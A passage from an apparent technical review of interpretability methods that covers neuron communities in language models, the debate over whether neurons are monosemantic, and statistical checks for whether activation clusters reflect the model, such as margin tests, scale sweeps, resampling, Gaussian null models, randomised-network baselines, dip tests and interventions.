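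One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons changed the model's predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99, where 0 means the probabilities stay the same. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Keeping only the community's six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053.

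Removing any one of the six neurons in this community made almost no difference. The neurons partly substitute for each other, so testing them one at a time would have missed their function. By contrast, removing one neuron from a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Communities of at most 128 neurons passed all the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. In a smaller experiment, the figure was 9.9%, compared with 2.9% for communities whose neurons were shuffled within layers. This baseline is strict because it preserves each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appears. The effect is therefore real, but it covers a small share of the model's behaviour. About 42% of the classified communities dealt with common phrases such as "each other", and under 4% with retrieval or computation. The method examines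 only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find mechanisms that involve several positions.

### Whether each neuron belongs in one group

All these methods put each neuron in exactly one group at a time, which would be a poor fit if neurons had several unrelated functions. For years most interpretability researchers thought that neurons did. A well-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued that, because neurons mix functions in this way, they are not a natural unit for human understanding.

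In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this evidence had been misread. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributed many apparent mixtures to a neuron's original function spreading to related cases. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warned that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

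In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one main job, because a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of a Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so it helps recall two unrelated facts even though its output is consistent.

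*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that superposition may be common in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons, where interference would add too much noise. The older and newer views might then both be partly right, because a network could have fairly clear neurons and still have activations that are sums of many overlapping features.

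A model may need many neurons on each token even if the individual neurons are clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore have more neurons with potential partners on each token, which would make disjoint groups harder to find.

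Even a neuron with one role can belong to several groups. Earlier work found 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for addition, both in plain arithmetic and in questions about hours, months and weekdays. A partition can put these neurons in a cluster of their own or attach them to one kind of question, but it can't show that all four tasks share them. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their best single partition covered 5.7% of prompts, and pooling six partitions, which lets groups overlap, raised this to 10.3%. The increase also reflects the different group sizes at each $\gamma$, so it doesn't show how much overlap alone would help.

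Even if each pole of a neuron has only one job, the neuron can have two, but weight graphs and the community graph both give it a single vertex. Giving each pole its own vertex would be a simple improvement for graphs of joint use, because a neuron's positive and negative activations could then join different groups.

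## How to test whether a cluster reflects the model

Several common checks on a partition use only the clustered vectors, and data without clusters can pass some of them. Suppose a researcher runs spectral clustering with $k=2$ on 2,000 activations drawn from a single ten-dimensional Gaussian, with standard deviation 5 along one axis and 1 along the other nine.

A random walk on the graph shows where the cut goes. In a large sample, a walker at position $x$ on an axis with standard deviation $s$ lands on average at $rx$ after one step, where

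$$r = \frac{2s^2}{2s^2+\sigma^2} .$$

The position is therefore an eigenvector of the walk, and its eigenvalue in the normalised Laplacian is $1-r$. This eigenvalue is smallest for the longest axis, so spectral clustering cuts the cloud in half across that axis.

Testing two clusters for a difference on the data that defined them is pointless, because cutting any bell curve in half produces a large difference in means. Here the means of the two halves are 8 apart, or about 59 standard errors, and the split accounts for 47% of the variance. The eigenvalues are more informative. At σ = 5 they begin 0, 0.33, 0.56, 0.70, without the jump after the second that would suggest two clusters.

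### The margin check

This check compares the spectral partition with the maximum-margin one, which single linkage finds. We compute the minimum spanning tree, record the lengths of its $(k-1)$th and $k$th longest edges, and delete the $k-1$ longest edges to get the single-linkage partition. We then use the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two partitions agree (0 for chance agreement, 1 for a perfect match).

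If the partitions match and the last deleted edge is much longer than the next, the clusters lie on either side of the widest gap. A small difference between the edges means little, because almost any sample has one. The elongated cloud fails this test because its longest tree edge almost always leads to a stray point. Single linkage therefore separates one item from the other 1,999, and the adjusted Rand index is 0.

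A cluster can pass the test because of a gap that comes from the text rather than the model, as with the copies of a licence notice. Real groups can also fail it. Favati and colleagues note that tree-based clustering is highly unstable when the data contain noise or outliers, and the two groups with means 4 apart in 4,096 dimensions would fail even though spectral clustering recovers them.

### The scale sweep

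A scale sweep tests whether the partition depends on σ. It runs the clustering at many values of σ, from the typical nearest-neighbour distance to several times the largest distance, and computes the adjusted Rand index between every pair of results. For two equal clusters, moving 2% of the items to the other cluster gives an index of about 0.92.

One could instead keep the σ that scores best on some measure of quality. Favati and colleagues point out that this score may rise and fall repeatedly as σ changes, so trying only a few values can miss the best one. They also note that the partition with the best score may not be the one a person would choose.

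Theory predicts that, for a great deal of data, the partition will stay the same over a long range of σ at both the small and the large end, so this stability is weak evidence that a cluster reflects the model. As σ shrinks, the partition approaches that of single linkage, at least until the computer rounds the similarities to zero. When σ is large, each similarity $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$ is close to $1 - d^2/\sigma^2$. Removing the part of the similarity matrix that reflects the degrees leaves a matrix proportional to the inner products of the centred items. Its leading eigenvector gives each item's position along the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, so spectral clustering with $k=2$ cuts the data across that direction.

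The elongated cloud passes the scale sweep because its cut is in the same place at every σ well above the distances between neighbours. The spectral partition is therefore also worth comparing with a simple split along the first principal component. If the two agree, as they do here, the graph has added nothing. When Gordon and colleagues clustered susceptibility vectors, they guarded against this problem by standardising the vectors to remove the variation common to all predictions, which would otherwise have dominated the distances.

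### Resampling whole documents

Resampling tests whether other text from the same source would give the same clusters. The researcher splits the documents, rather than the tokens, into two random halves, removes passages that occur in both, and clusters each half. The researcher then assigns the items of one half to the clusters of the other, for example by nearest neighbour, and compares these labels with the items' original ones. For learned features, the researcher should also retrain the dictionary from another random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries with the popular TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features active, depended more on the seed than those trained with a sparsity penalty.

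von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering Stability*, reviews what theory says about this kind of test. Define the instability of a method as

$$\mathrm{Instab}(k,n) = E\big[d(\mathcal C, \mathcal C')\big] ,$$

where $\mathcal C$ and $\mathcal C'$ are the clusterings of two independent samples of size $n$, and $d$ is the share of items with different labels after matching the clusters as well as possible. Suppose the method always finds the best partition by its criterion. If the limiting criterion has a unique best partition, the instability tends to zero as $n$ grows. If several partitions tie, it stays positive. With three equally good partitions, for example, two samples lead to different ones two times out of three.

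This result holds whether or not $k$ is the right number of clusters. In one of von Luxburg's examples, the data have three groups, two of which are close together. With $k=2$, k-means always merges the close pair, so the clustering is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong. The result also applies to other consistent methods, including spectral clustering.

The elongated cloud is another example. With 2,000 items in each sample, only about 2% of the items change sides between samples, and the adjusted Rand index is above 0.9. Stability here shows that the cloud has one longest axis, because in a sphere every direction would be equally good and the cut would be unstable. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) adopts a stricter principle, that a meaningful clustering must be both good and the only good one, and resampling tests only the second condition.

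Instability is more informative than stability. von Luxburg concludes that an unstable boundary tends to run through a dense region, and that k-means with random starting points is often unstable when $k$ is too large, because different starts split different groups. Researchers who keep only the best of many starts miss this instability. The argument applies to around ten clusters, not a hundred, so it gives little support to partitions into 400 or 1,000. Instability also tends to grow with $k$ in data without clusters, so researchers have to compare it with the instability of artificial data.

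### Gaussian null data

A null model shows what the method finds in data that has no clusters. The best-known version for clusters is SigClust, which treats a single multivariate bell curve as one cluster. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) describes and improves it.

1. Split the data with 2-means (k-means with two clusters) and compute the cluster index, the variance within the clusters divided by the total variance.
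2. Estimate the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of the covariance matrix.
3. Draw many artificial samples of the same size from a bell curve with these eigenvalues.
4. Split each one in the same way and count how often its index is as low as the real one.

Huang and colleagues proved that the best split of a bell curve has the index

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j} ,$$

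so the split accounts for a share $\frac2\pi \lambda_1/\sum_j\lambda_j$ of the variance. The table compares this share with that of four kinds of data. The separate groups have standard deviation 1 in each of ten dimensions.

| Data | Variance the split accounts for | Same for a matching bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elongated cloud | 47% | 47% |
| Two groups with means 10 apart | 71% | 47% |
| Evenly filled interval | 75% | 64% |
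| Evenly filled ring | 41% | 32% |

The elongated cloud correctly fails, because it is a sample from the null model. But in a large sample the interval and the ring pass, even though neither has a gap. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform data do not count as one cluster by their definition. A pass therefore shows only that the data do not follow a single bell curve.

The null data must have the same covariance as the real data. A common shortcut, which von Luxburg mentions, is to shuffle each coordinate separately across items. If the long axis of the cloud points equally along all ten coordinates, shuffling turns the cloud into a sphere. A split accounts for only about 6% of the sphere's variance, so the 47% it accounts for in the real cloud looks like overwhelming evidence of clusters.

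Estimating the covariance is difficult when there are fewer items than dimensions. The original SigClust raised every small eigenvalue to an estimated noise level, which can make the total variance too large and the artificial clouds too round. Huang and colleagues showed that SigClust then finds clusters far too often when one eigenvalue is huge, as is typical of GPT-2 activations. They instead subtract a constant from the large eigenvalues to make the total variance right. This correction can fail when the large eigenvalues are only modestly large, so they combine the two methods. Collecting many more items than dimensions avoids most of the difficulty.

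The test should also use the statistic that the clustering method optimises. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes an obvious small cluster of outliers that SigClust cannot validate because 2-means splits the main group instead. For spectral clustering, a researcher can run the whole procedure on the artificial samples and compare normalised cuts or eigenvalue gaps. For more than two clusters, *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) extends the Gaussian test to hierarchical clustering.

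### Randomised networks

Gaussian data have the right covariance but no connection to text. To find out what the text and the architecture contribute without training, one can run the same text through a network with random weights and cluster its activations.

Results for learned features suggest that clusters from a randomised network would often look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. In many settings, especially for the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Scores were near chance in a control that gave each token a new random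 vector every time it appeared.

A random network still gives a token the same starting vector each time it appears, and its later activations preserve some of that similarity. Clustering those activations should therefore be able to produce a cluster of commas even without any training.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the networks, the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature, which is low if one token accounts for most of the activation. It rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared features from an ordinary and a randomised Pythia-70m and found only small similarities between them. So the two networks' features may differ even if they are about equally easy to describe. A useful comparison of clusters would therefore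 match them between the trained and random networks and report how many tokens each cluster contains and how coherent it looks.

Randomising all the weights is a limited test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends other baselines, such as resetting a single block or using a checkpoint from early in training. For example, if a cluster is already present when only the token embeddings are trained, the later layers did not have to learn it.

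### Tests for more than one density peak

The *dip test* asks whether numbers on a line have more than one density peak. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) defines the dip of a cumulative distribution $F$ as

$$\mathrm{Dip}(F) = \inf_{G}\,\sup_x |F(x) - G(x)| ,$$

where $G$ ranges over all distributions with a single peak. The test rejects a single peak if the dip is larger than one would expect by chance, usually judged against samples from a uniform distribution.

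Activations have many dimensions, so the researcher first has to choose a direction to project them onto, and it is easy to choose one that creates two peaks. If there are fewer items than dimensions, some direction almost always projects each group onto a single point, no matter how the items were divided. More data reduces this risk. According to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026), every projection of a Gaussian sample onto a line looks Gaussian when items vastly outnumber dimensions, but non-Gaussian projections exist when the two numbers are comparable. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) studies how restricting the search to a smaller subspace affects the problem.

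A safer method is the "hunt-and-test" procedure in *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023), which uses one half of the data to find the separating direction and the other half for the dip test. For activations, each half should again consist of whole documents. Testing many directions requires a stricter significance threshold.

The elongated cloud fails this test because its projection onto any direction chosen in advance is a bell curve with one peak. The two groups 4 apart in 4,096 dimensions would pass with enough items to estimate the line through their means. But a failure doesn't prove there is only one group, because the sum of two equal bell curves has only one peak when their means are less than two standard deviations apart.

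Data without a gap can still pass the test. If an evenly filled ring is projected onto a diameter, the result has two peaks, one at each end, because more of the ring lies near the ends. The same happens when a researcher tests the second eigenvector instead of a direction in activation space. For evenly spread points on an interval, its entries are values of a cosine, which bunch up near −1 and 1. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) warns that clustering itself can also create apparent peaks. If a researcher cuts a cloud into three slices and tests only the outer two, the missing slice leaves a gap.

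*An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies the dip test to the distances between all pairs of items, which avoids having to choose a direction. This method works poorly for high-dimensional groups that differ only slightly. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, the distances within and between groups are so similar that they form a single peak.

### Intervention

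None of these checks can show whether the model uses a cluster. Suppose someone adds a neuron to one MLP block, sets it to 1,000 for French text and −1,000 for all other text, and gives it outgoing weights of zero. The block's activations now form two widely separated groups that pass the margin, stability and density checks, but the model's output is unchanged. Any test that uses only one layer's activations gives the same result whatever the later layers do with them. Comparing the model with a randomised network doesn't solve this, because it tests only whether training produced the cluster.

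In an intervention, the researcher changes what defines the cluster and measures how the model's predictions change. For a cluster of neurons or features, the researcher can set its members to zero or to their average values. For a cluster of activations, the researcher can use a form of *patching* that replaces only the component along the separating direction with its value from an item in the other cluster. The researcher should use new prompts, predict the change in advance where possible, and repeat the test on random groups or directions.

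Random groups need to match the cluster in more than size. In the elongated cloud, removing the separating direction removes 74% of the variance, while removing a random direction removes 10% on average, so the first could have a larger effect simply because it changes the activations more. A fair control changes the activation by the same distance. For neurons, it also matches the cluster's layers and typical activity, as the shuffled communities of Shilov and colleagues partly did.

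Even a well-designed intervention can miss a real function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasises that redundancy between pathways hides the effect of removing one. It also cites causal methods that found explanations in random networks, and patches that worked by activating a pathway the model does not normally use.

An intervention is more likely to succeed when it is fitted to the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested edits meant to make a model place Paris in Japan but still treat French as its language. They trained a mask to choose which feature values to copy from another city. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72, and dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to random starting points scored 0.73.

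The second kind of dictionary was only partly random, because training could change its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change. With completely fixed random directions, the score was 0.57 to 0.62. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target and success at preserving everything else. Learned directions therefore helped considerably, but a researcher would not know how much without the random baseline. A cluster needs to be compared with random groups in the same way, with as much fitting allowed for the random groups as for the cluster.

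An intervention can also show that a direction affects a model's output without showing that the clusters do. Suppose the output changes steadily with position along the long axis of the cloud of activations. Moving an activation 8 units along this axis, from one half of the cloud to the other, then changes the output far more than moving it 8 units in a random direction. But moving it from −12 to −4, within one half, changes the output just as much, so crossing the boundary has no special effect. If the model treated the halves as two categories, its output should change mainly near the boundary. The test therefore has to compare equal steps within a cluster and across the boundary.
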